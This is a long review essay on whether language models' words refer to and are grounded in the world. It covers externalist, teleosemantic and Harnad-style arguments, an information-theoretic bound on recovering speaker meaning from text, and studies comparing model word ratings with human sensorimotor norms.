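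Intentions are a harder problem. As *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out, Kripke himself thought that a speaker borrows a word's reference only by intending to use the word as the people he got it from do. Luke intends this without thinking, while a parrot that repeats "Peano" presumably doesn't intend it at all. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention cannot be very demanding, since small children succeed in referring without being able to explain what a linguistic community is. They leave open whether an LLM has even an implicit intention of this kind. A chatbot arguably has one if all it takes is a disposition to follow the community's usage and accept correction, but if it takes consciousness or goals of one's own, nobody can currently say with confidence whether a chatbot qualifies.

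Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, whom Mandelkern and Linzen cite, argue that LLMs are not members of the community but that their words refer anyway, because the models are causally sensitive to whether their data is intelligible. The word "Peano" on a photocopied page likewise refers to Peano, although the photocopier refers to nobody. Mandelkern and Linzen also limit their claim to the model's words and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is talking about her may care more about whether the model itself refers.

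Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy reply from the internalist side, which explains meaning mainly through what goes on in speakers' minds. They accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions, most clearly proper names, but warn against extending it to language in general. The word "person" illustrates why. An "eight persons" sign in a lift is about bodies and their weight. In law, a company can be a person. A man may say that his wife, who has dementia, is no longer the person he married. All these uses have a history that leads back to human beings, but that history does not determine which use a speaker has in mind. To mean one in particular, the speaker needs a suitable concept and some sense of the context.

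Mandelkern and Linzen note that a model might belong to many linguistic communities at once, because its training data comes from all of them, and that this could make it somewhat indeterminate what its words refer to. The effect is probably slight for "elm". It may be larger for "person", because the training data includes writers who didn't apply the word to slaves and others who apply it to chimpanzees. People also encounter mixed usage, on a smaller scale, and mostly adopt the usage of those around them, but a model that plays many personas may not settle on one usage.

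### Internal states with the job of tracking the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply a different theory, teleosemantics, which philosophers developed for animals' brains. On this theory, what a representation is about depends on its function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped past animals with hearts survive and so explains why hearts exist today. Similarly, certain neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, because evolution favoured animals in which those neurons responded to edges.

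Functions are useful here because they allow for mistakes. Suppose an internal state of a security camera's software becomes active when the camera is pointed at people, and also when it is pointed at shop mannequins at dusk. If the state were about whatever activates it, it would be about both people and mannequins at dusk, and it could never be wrong. If its function is to detect people, its response to a mannequin is a mistake.

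The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) states two conditions that follow from the theory. A system's internal states must "stand in appropriate causal-informational relations to the world", and they must have "a history of selection that has endowed them with the function" of carrying that information. Selection here includes learning as well as evolution, so training could meet the second condition.

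The case that models meet the first condition is that people write what they do partly because of what happens around them, so their text carries information about the world, which training passes on to the model. This connection is indirect, but people are also connected to many things only indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, for example, but they can think and talk about it because they have heard about it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who give this example, acknowledge that a text-trained model differs from people in depending on such reports for everything.

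Their argument for the second condition relies mainly on post-training. Suppose human raters mark down a reply that says a person can safely go two weeks without water. Training on such ratings strengthens internal activity that helps produce the preferred answer. If the raters were told to favour true answers, the model's success depends partly on what happens to people who go without water. A state inside the model would then exist in its current form partly because it carried information about human bodies, and carrying that information would be its function. The model can still make mistakes, and when it does, the state has failed at its function.

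#### Whether pretraining alone is enough

If any stage of training meets the first condition, pretraining does, because the model gets most of its text then. It is less clear whether pretraining can meet the second, because the training penalty does not depend on whether a sentence matches the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it is more efficient for a model to track situations than to memorise wordings, because there are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations. As an invented example, suppose a corpus describes people in 20 kinds of situation, such as being hungry, lost or bereaved, and each can be put in 500 ways. A model that memorised what tends to follow each wording would need 10,000 sets of continuations. A model that identified the situation first would need only 20, though it would also have to learn to sort the wordings. Since a model has a limited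 number of parameters, training should favour internal states that track the situation. Training would then have selected those states because they carry information about the situation.

The best evidence comes from the model trained on Othello games. Its internal activity marked each square of the board as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers changed a square in that activity from "yours" to "mine", the model predicted moves that fitted the altered board. So the model was using the state of the board to predict moves.

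But Othello has a fixed board and strict rules, so a record of the moves determines the position exactly. Writing about people is much less constrained, so Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that pretraining may be enough in limited domains. In a later blog post, also called "The Vector Grounding Problem", they again make the claim tentatively and say it is most plausible for domains with formal constraints.

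The word "person" raises a further difficulty, because a corpus is full of novels, jokes, hypothetical cases and lies. To predict the next word of a novel, a model has to keep track of a widow's grief even though the widow never existed. Pretraining therefore selects for states that track whoever a text describes, real or not. Characters in novels behave as they do because the novelists knew real people, so these states have an indirect connection with real grief. But it is hard to see why their function would be to carry information about actual people rather than about the people in the text. Although news reports and medical records put more pressure on a model to get the facts right, even there training rewards agreement with the document, including its mistakes. So pretraining alone probably gives a model states that carry information about people, but it is doubtful that it gives them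 the function of doing so. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Patrick Butlin drew a similar distinction on other grounds in 2021, arguing that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for plain language models.

#### Objections to the post-training argument

Cojocariu argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. One reason to agree is that raters can have false beliefs. If most of them believe that humans use only a tenth of their brains, training favours a model that repeats the myth. The internal state that training selects might then have the function of tracking what raters believe about people, which only partly matches the truth.

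Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory allows a state to represent the world inaccurately, so a model's mistakes do not refute it. Human involvement in training does not refute it either, because they distinguish between how a model's states come to have meaning, which may well depend on people, and whether the states then have that meaning without anyone interpreting them. A child also learns much of what she knows from adults' approval and correction. But she can sometimes discover that the adults were wrong, while a model that has contact with the facts only through its raters has no way to discover their mistakes. Their argument is therefore more convincing where raters look things up, or where a task has a result that does not depend on anyone's opinion, than where raters go by what sounds right. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit it to domains in which the training put weight on factual accuracy.

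Even if both conditions hold, the state that is active when a model writes "person" may not stand for exactly what we mean by the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly "alien", because the model was trained for different ends from those that shaped us. For example, the most useful category for predicting text might be "whatever speaks and has feelings in this passage". That category would include talking animals, ghosts and chatbots, and might leave out a coma patient whom nobody in the passage addresses.

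### Whether grounding requires action

Harnad does not think any of this solves his problem. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, he says that a system's words are grounded only if it can do things in the world with what the words name. He separates a version of Alan Turing's test in which a machine must be indistinguishable from a person in what it can say from a second version, in which it must also be a robot that is indistinguishable from a person in what it can do. LLMs are candidates for the first version only, and he thinks they pass it by cheating with a superhuman collection of crib notes.

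Language still plays a large part in his account. A learner first grounds some words directly, by trial and error. She learns which features distinguish edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, for example, by getting feedback when she is wrong. She can then ground new words indirectly, through definitions that use words she has already grounded. Harnad and his colleagues analysed dictionaries and found that as few as about 1,000 words can be enough to learn all the others through definitions. He argues that an LLM has not grounded even these. It can still teach a person new words, as a printed dictionary can, because only the learner's words need grounding.

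People who learn much of what they know from testimony seem to be a counterexample, but they also have experience of their own. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a correspondent compares LLMs to blind people, who know a great deal about colour from what sighted people tell them. Harnad replies that blind people understand these descriptions because they have grounded enough words in their own experience of touch, sound and movement. The same was true of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. His reply seems right as far as it goes. These cases show that testimony can add a great deal to what a person understands from experience.

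Mandelkern and Linzen invent a case much closer to a language model's. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages directly from his brain, and he gradually learns to use it well. One day he writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that he means it, and that if he writes about Peano he is referring to Peano. Harnad would have to say that Izzy's words are ungrounded, since he has never done anything with what they name. But the example may persuade partly because Izzy is human. He has a body, a brain that evolved to deal with people and objects, and presumably a wish to get out. It is less obvious that a machine in the same chamber would mean what it wrote or refer to Peano.

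Harnad's criterion should presumably depend on how someone learned a word, not on what they can do now. A woman who becomes completely paralysed can no longer pick up an apple, but her word "apple" is still about apples. This reading brings Harnad closer to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who also appeal to a history of learning but disagree with him about whether the learning must involve a body.

To show that senses are not enough, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an imaginary model trained on complete recordings of what people see, hear, feel and do, but only to predict the next moment. Its concept of a person would include faces and voices, but it would still be predicting a recording, just as an LLM predicts a text. They apply the same reasoning to real robots. SayCan, a Google system, used an LLM to break instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. Nobody retrained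 the LLM based on whether the apple arrived, so the robot's body added nothing to what the LLM's words were about. Having images in its corpus does not settle whether a current model's words are about real things either. In newer systems such as Gemini Robotics, however, developers train the network that controls the robot on actions and their results. Even Harnad might grant that some of such a system's words were on the way to being grounded, though he would want the robot to match a person's abilities before he called them grounded.

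"Person" is an unusual word in this dispute because chatbots interact with the things it names. A chatbot never handles an apple, but it talks with people, and developers train it on how people rated its replies. This is a form of trial and error with feedback from people, but it falls short of the process Harnad describes, in which a learner discovers how to tell members of a category from non-members. During post-training, a model seldom has to distinguish a person from anything else. It gets the same kind of feedback whether a human or another AI did the rating, and it isn't penalized for treating the two alike.

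### What reference would leave open

Even if one of these arguments succeeds and a model's word "person" refers to people, the model may still know very little about them. Luke refers to Peano even though the only thing he has heard about him is false. Similarly, a model could refer to people and believe that they feel no pain before the age of two, much as some doctors once believed that newborn babies feel no pain.

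Even if a model's words refer to real people, the model may not be able to recognise a person. Someone can use the word "elm" to refer to elms and still walk past one every day without knowing it. Similarly, a model might write accurately about people in general but fail to recognise that the records it is about to delete belong to people.

Understanding requires more than having states that are about real things. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer's reading changes with the temperature without the thermometer understanding temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière would agree about the thermometer, since they say explicitly that a state can have content in a system that understands nothing. Neurons that detect edges, for example, represent edges without knowing anything about them. The model-based accounts of understanding that Chen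 and colleagues describe would require the state for "person" to work together with many others, so that the model could track what a person believes, wants and will probably do next.

Reference also does not give a model a reason to act. A model could write "A person has fainted in the lift" about a real woman and have an accurate idea of what fainting is and how dangerous it can be. Whether it then tells someone to open the doors depends on what its training has disposed it to do.

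## How much of what people mean can be recovered from their words alone

A model may connect the message "I'm fine" with the real woman who sent it and still not know what she meant. She might be saying that she is well, reproaching someone, asking for sympathy, ending the conversation or making a joke. In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) prove an upper limit on how often anyone who sees only the words can pick the right meaning.

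### The bound

Their theorem uses three quantities that vary from one occasion to the next. M is the meaning the speaker intends. U is the utterance, which is just the words. C is the context, which is everything else the speaker and listener share, including who they are, what they can see and what they said earlier.

H(M|U) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains for someone who knows the words. Like the training penalty, it comes in bits. It is the lowest average penalty anyone could achieve by assigning probabilities to the possible meanings after reading the words. It has two parts:

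H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even when the listener knows the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume it is usually small, because people mostly understand each other. The second part is the information the context adds to the words.

Now let p be the probability that a guess based on the words alone is right, and let |M| be the number of possible meanings, which must be at least three. Then

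p ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(|M| − 1)

where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right.

The formula comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result. Suppose someone guesses the meaning from the words, and a friend who knows the answer corrects him. The friend first says whether the guess was right, which takes H₂(p) bits on average. If it was wrong, she also says which of the other |M| − 1 meanings is correct, which takes at most log₂(|M| − 1) bits. These corrections have to remove all the uncertainty that the words left, H(M|U), so H(M|U) is at most H₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(|M| − 1). Rearranging this gives the bound.

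A model computes its representation from the words, so no representation can beat the bound. If two people send the same message and nothing else, the model's internal activity is the same for both, and so is its best guess. If one is well and the other is asking for help, that guess is wrong about at least one. More parameters or more training text may change the guess, but it will still be the same for both senders.

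Suppose "I'm fine" has the five meanings above and leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty. Since log₂ 4 is 2, the bound becomes p ≤ 1 − (1.5 − H₂(p)) / 2. Because p is on both sides, one has to find the ceiling by trial. At p = 0.69 the right-hand side is about 0.697, so the bound allows 69%. At p = 0.70 it is about 0.691, so the bound rules out 70%. The ceiling is about 69.4%. If people who know the situation can always tell which meaning the sender intends, the context would have supplied all 1.5 bits.

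Even the best possible reader may fall well short of this ceiling. A reader could reach it if the sender was well 69.4% of the time and the other four meanings were equally common, at about 7.7% each. But the remaining uncertainty is also exactly 1.5 bits if three meanings have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% and the other two never occur, and then the best guess is right only half the time.

The bound also counts only single best guesses. In the first case, a listener would be right most often by taking every "I'm fine" literally, but would then miss every request for sympathy. A careful listener would keep the 7.7% in mind and perhaps ask another question. The answer would be a new utterance, and Cheng and Cotterell don't analyse conversations of more than one turn.

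### How close real models came

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the bound on small artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and 15 words. Ten of the words always meant the same thing. The other five changed meaning with the context, so a word might have the third meaning in one context and the fourth in the next. If speakers used only these five words, a listener who didn't know the context could do no better than chance, or 10%. As speakers used the fixed words more often, the bound rose, and so did the accuracy of a small network trained to guess the meanings, though it always stayed below the bound.

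For a real language, Cheng and Cotterell used Mandarin Chinese, whose speakers often drop a pronoun that the listener can work out. After dinner, for example, someone can ask "Have chewing gum?" to mean "Do you have chewing gum?" The data came from television subtitles that Wang, Tu and colleagues had collected in *Translating Pro-Drop Languages with Reconstruction Models* (2018). Cheng and Cotterell kept the 904,996 subtitles with exactly one pronoun, which was missing from the Chinese in 20.3% of cases. They ran a sample of 50,000 through six models and trained small networks to identify which of 12 pronouns was correct from the models' internal activity.

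They calculated a ceiling of 0.93 or 0.94 (the paper gives both figures). A simple rule that reads the pronoun when it is present and guesses "I" when it is missing scored 0.85, and none of the models did much better. Four-fifths of the subtitles contain the pronoun, so the rule must have guessed only about a quarter of the missing ones correctly.

Cheng and Cotterell's method of calculating the ceiling makes this result hard to interpret. They treated every subtitle as one of 13 forms (the 12 pronouns and a gap) and ignored the rest of the sentence. But the models read whole sentences, and a question about chewing gum is more likely to be about "you" than about "them". The true ceiling for the models must therefore be at least as high as the one they calculated, and is probably higher. So the models' failure to beat the simple rule may reflect their own limits, or those of the small networks,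 more than the limits of the words. The answers were also imperfect, because Wang and colleagues identified the missing pronouns automatically by matching the Chinese subtitles with English ones.

The other test used a colour-naming game. In *Colors in Context*, Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues (2017) had shown pairs of people the same three patches of colour and asked one player to describe a target patch so that the other could click on it. The listeners were right 97% of the time when the colours were far apart and 83% when all three were similar. Speakers could give the same target different colour names depending on the other two patches, and a description such as "darker" could be understood only by comparing the patches.

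Cheng and Cotterell used 38,975 successful rounds to measure how closely one could locate the target colour from the description alone. They counted a guess as correct if it was within 0.2 of the target, on a scale where each of the three dimensions of colour runs from 0 to 1. They calculated a ceiling on accuracy of 0.70, and every model fell below it. This task was harder than that of the players, who only had to choose between three patches.

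The figure of 0.70 is less secure than the bound for separate meanings. To handle a continuous range of colours, Cheng and Cotterell place markers at least twice the tolerance apart and assign each colour to its nearest marker. They then argue that a guess within the tolerance must have the same nearest marker as the true colour, but this fails near the boundaries between markers. With markers at 0 and 2 on a line and a tolerance of 1, a guess of 1.1 is within the tolerance of a true value of 0.9, but the nearest marker to the guess is 2 and the nearest to the true value is 0. So the proof does not rule out a reader doing better than 0.70. Cheng and Cotterell also estimated the ambiguity of the descriptions with a classifier that used the models' internal activity. If the classifier missed something in the words, the estimated ceiling could be too low.

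The largest of the six models had 14 billion parameters, and Cheng and Cotterell think stronger models might come closer to the ceilings. Three of the six had also been trained on images, but this didn't help them much with the pronouns. The test gave them only the words, so they had no more information about the occasion than the text-only models did.

### An earlier theorem about another kind of meaning

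Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) reached a conclusion that sounds similar in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They asked whether a learner could work out what expressions mean if it only found out which ones were equal. Computer programs contain clues of this kind. For example, a programmer who writes a test that 2 + 2 equals 4 expects the test to pass, which reveals something about what the expressions stand for. The hypothetical learner in the theorem gets more help than any corpus would give. It can pick any two expressions and any surrounding text, and an oracle tells it whether they have the same value there.

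The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one that has the same value as the expression it is given. Two expressions with the same value lead it to the same string, so that string's place in the order can represent their meaning.

If values depend on the surrounding text, the learner can fail. For example, the languages in a family might differ only in a secret number, which may be infinite. Programs in these languages check whether some ordinary number is smaller than the secret one. A learner that has tried every number up to 1,000, and found that each was smaller, cannot tell whether the secret number is 1,001 or infinite. Trying more numbers can never show that it is infinite.

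But the learner fails only because it must answer perfectly for every number, however large. If nobody used a number above a million, the learner could find out all it needed with about 20 questions, halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder to learn than code, but they say they have proved nothing about natural language.

The favourable half of their theorem doesn't apply to natural language either. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) proves that natural language breaks the rule that an expression keeps the same value everywhere. Statements about belief, for example, break it because someone may believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without believing that Samuel Clemens did, even though both names refer to the same man.

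The 2021 theorem is about what expressions stand for, while Cheng and Cotterell's is about what a speaker intends. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this as the distinction between linguistic meaning, which an expression keeps from one context to another, and speaker meaning. In Bender's umbrella example, the linguistic meaning of "Yes" was that it was raining. The man who said it may also have meant "take the umbrella", which would be speaker meaning. A model could know the linguistic meaning of an expression without knowing what the speaker meant by it.

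The two theorems also differ in what they limit. The 2021 theorem limits what a learner can find out about a language. Cheng and Cotterell's limits how well a reader can interpret a single utterance, even if the reader knows exactly how often each meaning goes with each utterance. Their bound therefore applies just as much to a native speaker who finds a note in the street that reads "I'm fine", even though their title is about learning from a corpus. It gives no reason to think that a model trained on text must understand people's words less well than a human who sees only the same words.

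### What patterns of writing can reveal

Other work suggests that text contains more information about linguistic meaning than the 2021 theorem might suggest. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) studies entailment, the relation between two sentences when the second must be true if the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". A concise writer will seldom put the second sentence after the first, because it adds nothing. The paper proves that if all writers were truthful and concise in this way, one could work out from a perfect language model's probabilities which sentences entail which.

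Nobody could get this information just by counting sentences. The researchers estimated that testing entailment between four-word sentences would take about 10 billion sentences, and between ten-word sentences about 10¹⁷. A model would have to generalise from sentences it had seen to ones it had not.

Real models do this to some extent, though not as the theory predicts. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried a version of the test on models such as Llama 2. On general collections of sentence pairs, the test detected entailment better than chance, but only when reversed. The models gave entailed sentences a higher probability than the theory predicts, because people repeat and explain themselves much more than its ideal writers do. In samples of books, news, reviews and encyclopaedia articles, between 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences followed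 from the five before them, compared with about 0.001% under a cautious estimate from the theory. Models that predicted ordinary text better also tended to do better on the reversed test. By learning how people write, they had apparently learned something about which statements follow from others.

### When the text describes the context

Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of the context, so their ceilings apply to a reader who sees only one utterance. A language model usually sees more. For example, it may read in a novel that two sisters have quarrelled, that one of them answered "I'm fine" and that she then slammed the door. The same mathematics applies if U includes this description, but less uncertainty remains. If the uncertainty falls from 1.5 bits to 0.5, the ceiling for five meanings rises from 69% to about 93%.

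Some kinds of writing put more of the context into words than others. Wang and colleagues compared Chinese texts with their English versions and found that 26.6% of the English pronouns were missing from the Chinese in subtitles, but only 7.4% in news reports. Characters in a television drama can see whom they are talking about, whereas a reporter has to tell strangers who did what. Private messages are probably more like the subtitles, since friends can leave out what they both know. A model trained mostly on writing for strangers therefore learns from text that states more of what people mean than the messages it may later have to interpret.

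Having the context in the text doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Li, Chen and He (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?*, gave models of up to 671 billion parameters the Chinese text around each omitted pronoun. When asked what the pronoun referred to, the models were right between a fifth and a third of the time. In a separate test, the models translated Chinese into English, and human judges found that they handled 35% to 44% of the omitted pronouns correctly.

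The researchers then marked the places where pronouns were missing, without saying whom they stood for. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, rose from 36% to 79%. In one telephone conversation, it had first translated a remark about missing an uncle as if the speaker missed him. With the gaps marked, it attributed the feeling to the man or boy under discussion. Much of the information it needed must have been in the text already. Even trained linguists find some of these tasks hard, and Li and colleagues left out the strongest models because of the cost. But the result shows that a model can misread people for reasons unrelated to Cheng and Cotterell's bound.

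### Single occasions and general facts

A doctor may know that a third of patients who say they take their tablets don't, without knowing which patients those are. Likewise, a model could know how often people who say "I'm fine" are unhappy, why they hide it and what tends to help, and still be unable to tell whether one particular sender is unhappy. Cheng and Cotterell's bound limits only this judgement about the individual. The bound already assumes that the reader knows how often each meaning goes with each utterance, so it is compatible with perfect knowledge of the general facts.

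That assumption doesn't mean a model can get such knowledge from text. In the experiments, the small networks learned from examples labelled with the right pronoun or colour. A corpus has few labels like these, but people sometimes write down what they or others meant. A diarist may write that she told everyone she was fine and then cried all evening, and a novelist can report what a character is thinking. From enough passages like these, a model could learn the usual reasons for saying "I'm fine" and when each is likely.

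Reporting bias affects this evidence too, because people who say they are fine and mean it rarely mention it later. A model may therefore learn the range of things people mean quite well but misjudge how common each one is.

A model can also learn about one person from enough text. With several years of a woman's messages, it might notice that she writes "I'm fine" with a full stop when she is angry. The bound would then apply to everything the model had read about her, and the uncertainty might be small. The model would still be uncertain about anything that nobody put into words and nobody could infer from them, such as a look across the room or a promise that she and her sister never mention. A camera or microphone could supply some of this, but the model would need access to its output when it read the message, and having learned from other people's pictures wouldn't be enough.

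M is what a speaker intends to convey, which may differ from his actual condition. A man can say he is fine, mean it, and have an undiagnosed disease. A model trained on descriptions of the early symptoms might identify the disease as a possibility from something else he had written, such as a complaint that he was always thirsty.

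## Which parts of human concepts text-trained models recover

A model can link constant thirst with diabetes without ever having been thirsty. But people's concept of thirst also includes the feeling of a dry mouth and the relief of the first drink. Psychologists measure these parts of concepts by asking large groups of people to rate words. Researchers can ask a model for the same ratings and see which parts it reproduces.

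### Rating four thousand words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used two collections of human word ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated English words for qualities such as how pleasant (valence), how exciting (arousal) and how easy to picture they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word names through each of six senses and through actions with each of five parts of the body. The sixth sense is interoception, the perception of states inside the body, such as hunger. About 4,442 words appear in both.

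The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate the same words. The models at first replied that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

The simpler of two comparisons takes one quality at a time and measures how closely the model's ranking of the words matches people's. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.93 for valence, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm.

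People also disagree with one another about such ratings, so the researchers compared how closely each model matched individual raters with how closely the raters matched each other. The table counts the qualities for which they found no credible evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Trained on images | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
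|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

The other measure, representational similarity analysis, combines several qualities. Suppose a rater gives pasta 3 for smell and 5 for taste, noodles 3 and 4, and roses 5 and 0. On a graph of these ratings, pasta and noodles are 1 unit apart, noodles and roses about 4.5, and pasta and roses about 5.4. The researchers calculated these distances for every pair of words, once from a person's ratings and once from a model's, and correlated the two lists. A model that halved all the human ratings would still score 1, because the distances would be in the same order. The score would fall if the model gave roses 5 for taste, because roses would then be closer to pasta than to noodles.

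On this measure, the OpenAI models scored only about 0.02 lower on the senses than on the non-sensorimotor qualities, but about 0.2 lower on actions. The Google models scored more than 0.2 lower on the senses and did about equally badly on actions. Xu and colleagues suggest that models do worse on actions because people describe movements less often than sights and sounds, or because one has to make a movement to represent it properly. The first explanation fits what Polanyi said about riding a bicycle.

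Agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other is a lower standard than it sounds. One person's ratings are noisy, so a model that gives something like the average opinion can agree with individuals better than they agree with each other, as GPT-4 did for sight and touch. The ratings also require little firsthand experience, since someone who has never eaten cinnamon can correctly say that people experience it mainly by taste and smell. Three of the four models therefore did surprisingly badly on the senses, and their lack of sensory experience cannot be the whole reason.

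Training on images may have helped GPT-4 and Gemini. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest for the qualities that human raters associate most closely with sight. This association explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's advantage, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI has not disclosed enough to separate their effects.

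*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison, between text models and versions of them to which developers had added vision. All the models answered written questions without pictures, such as whether a person's elbows are higher or lower than the hips when the hands are behind the back. Across four pairs of models, vision raised the score by an average of 2.32 percentage points. The best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69% right, compared with 86% for people. A model may therefore learn from pictures which things people see without learning much about how a body is arranged.

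All these models are now old. Xu and colleagues collected the GPT answers in mid-2023, though they report that the later DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. The closest thing to a replication on recent models is part of a 2026 study, which also tested what models mention when they aren't told which qualities to consider.

### What models mention without being asked

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, with experiments first run on people. In these experiments, participants see an abstract word, such as "justice", and list the properties, situations or associations that come to mind. In the first experiment, each model was given each of 293 nouns ten times and gave four responses each time. The researchers sorted the responses into four categories: sensorimotor experience,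 internal states and emotions, social matters, and verbal associations.

The first experiment also tested whether the mixture varied from word to word as it does for people. For example, if people mention feelings often for "betrayal" and seldom for "theory", a model scores well if it does too. The best model's correlation with the human answers, averaged over the four categories, was 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment, with 236 other abstract words and different categories, the correlations were 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people. In the first experiment, the models gave many more verbal associations than people did and mentioned internal states and emotions much less. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled each other more than they resembled people.

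Some of the gap may come from the method. In the first experiment, the original words were German, but the models received English translations. Ten runs of one model may also vary less than the answers of a group of people, and post-training may lead an assistant to give definitions when asked for associations. The use of another model to sort the answers is a less serious worry, because the correlation changed by only about 0.01 when humans sorted the answers of three leading models.

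The same 21 models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues named the qualities and asked for ratings. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, taste, movement, emotion and morality. The best model's average correlation with human ratings was 0.76, against an estimated 0.89 between people, and larger models did better than small ones. So the models have a good deal of information about how words relate to feelings and bodies, but when they answer freely, they don't use it as people do.

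A high score on direct questions therefore does not show that a model will take feelings into account when nobody asks about them. A model that correctly rates eviction as closely connected with fear might still help a landlord write an efficient eviction letter that makes no allowance for the tenant's fear. The experiments did not test anything like this, and a model that seldom lists feelings under "justice" might mention them readily when talking with a frightened person.

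### Information in the text that models failed to report

Simpler methods recover quite a lot of sensorimotor features from text, although Xu and colleagues' title suggests that text does not give a model these features. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected ratings of Mandarin words on the same six senses and five kinds of action. For 2,859 of the words, they also took vectors that a system had learned entirely from Chinese web pages and news. They fitted a simple formula that predicts each rating from a word's vector, and tested it on words they had left out.

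The predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.62 on average, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight. For example, people gave "longing" 4.15 out of 5 for internal sensation, and the formula predicted 3.61. It was further off on the taste of "breakfast", predicting 3.04 when people gave 4.50. Taste is hard to predict partly because most words have almost nothing to do with it, so the ratings vary little.

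Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* They trained GPT-4o mini further on human ratings of 2,358 English words. On a separate set of 1,572 words, its representational similarity to people rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the English score to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but that version also improved on actions, from 0.105 to 0.345.

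The training data contained only words and their numerical ratings, with no tastes or movements. To rate a new word such as "shouter" correctly, the model had to use what it already knew, including that shouting is loud and comes from the mouth. The ratings apparently taught it to express that knowledge on the scale. GPT-4o mini had also seen images during its original training, so we can't tell from this experiment alone what text contributed, but the Chinese vectors came from text only.

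It is less clear how well this training carries over to other tasks. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on the same kind of information presented as questions and answers, its ratings barely improved. A model that learns to give better ratings might still leave out sensations when it writes freely.

### Colour in text and in the minds of blind people

Colour is a good test of what text can convey, because a definition cannot tell a reader what red looks like. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues compared text-only models' representations of colour words with CIELAB, a three-dimensional map that places similar-looking colours close together. The models' arrangement of colours partly matched CIELAB's, and larger models matched it better than smaller ones. Presumably the models could learn this from text because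 people describe things as reddish orange or bluish green, but hardly ever as reddish green.

More recent work shows where in a model this information is. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that the match with human colour perception peaks in the early to middle layers and declines by the last one. The paper attributes the decline to the later layers preparing to choose a word, a task for which the visual similarity of colours matters less. The peak match was three to four times as high for descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", as for those without one, such as "dull teal". Models trained on images may still capture finer distinctions better. According to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen networks and found that CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions, came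 closest to people's fine judgements of colour similarity.

Many people who have been blind from birth know that red is closer to orange than to green and can reason about what colours cause, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind and sighted adults also judge the similarity of visual words, such as "sparkle" and "glimpse", almost identically.

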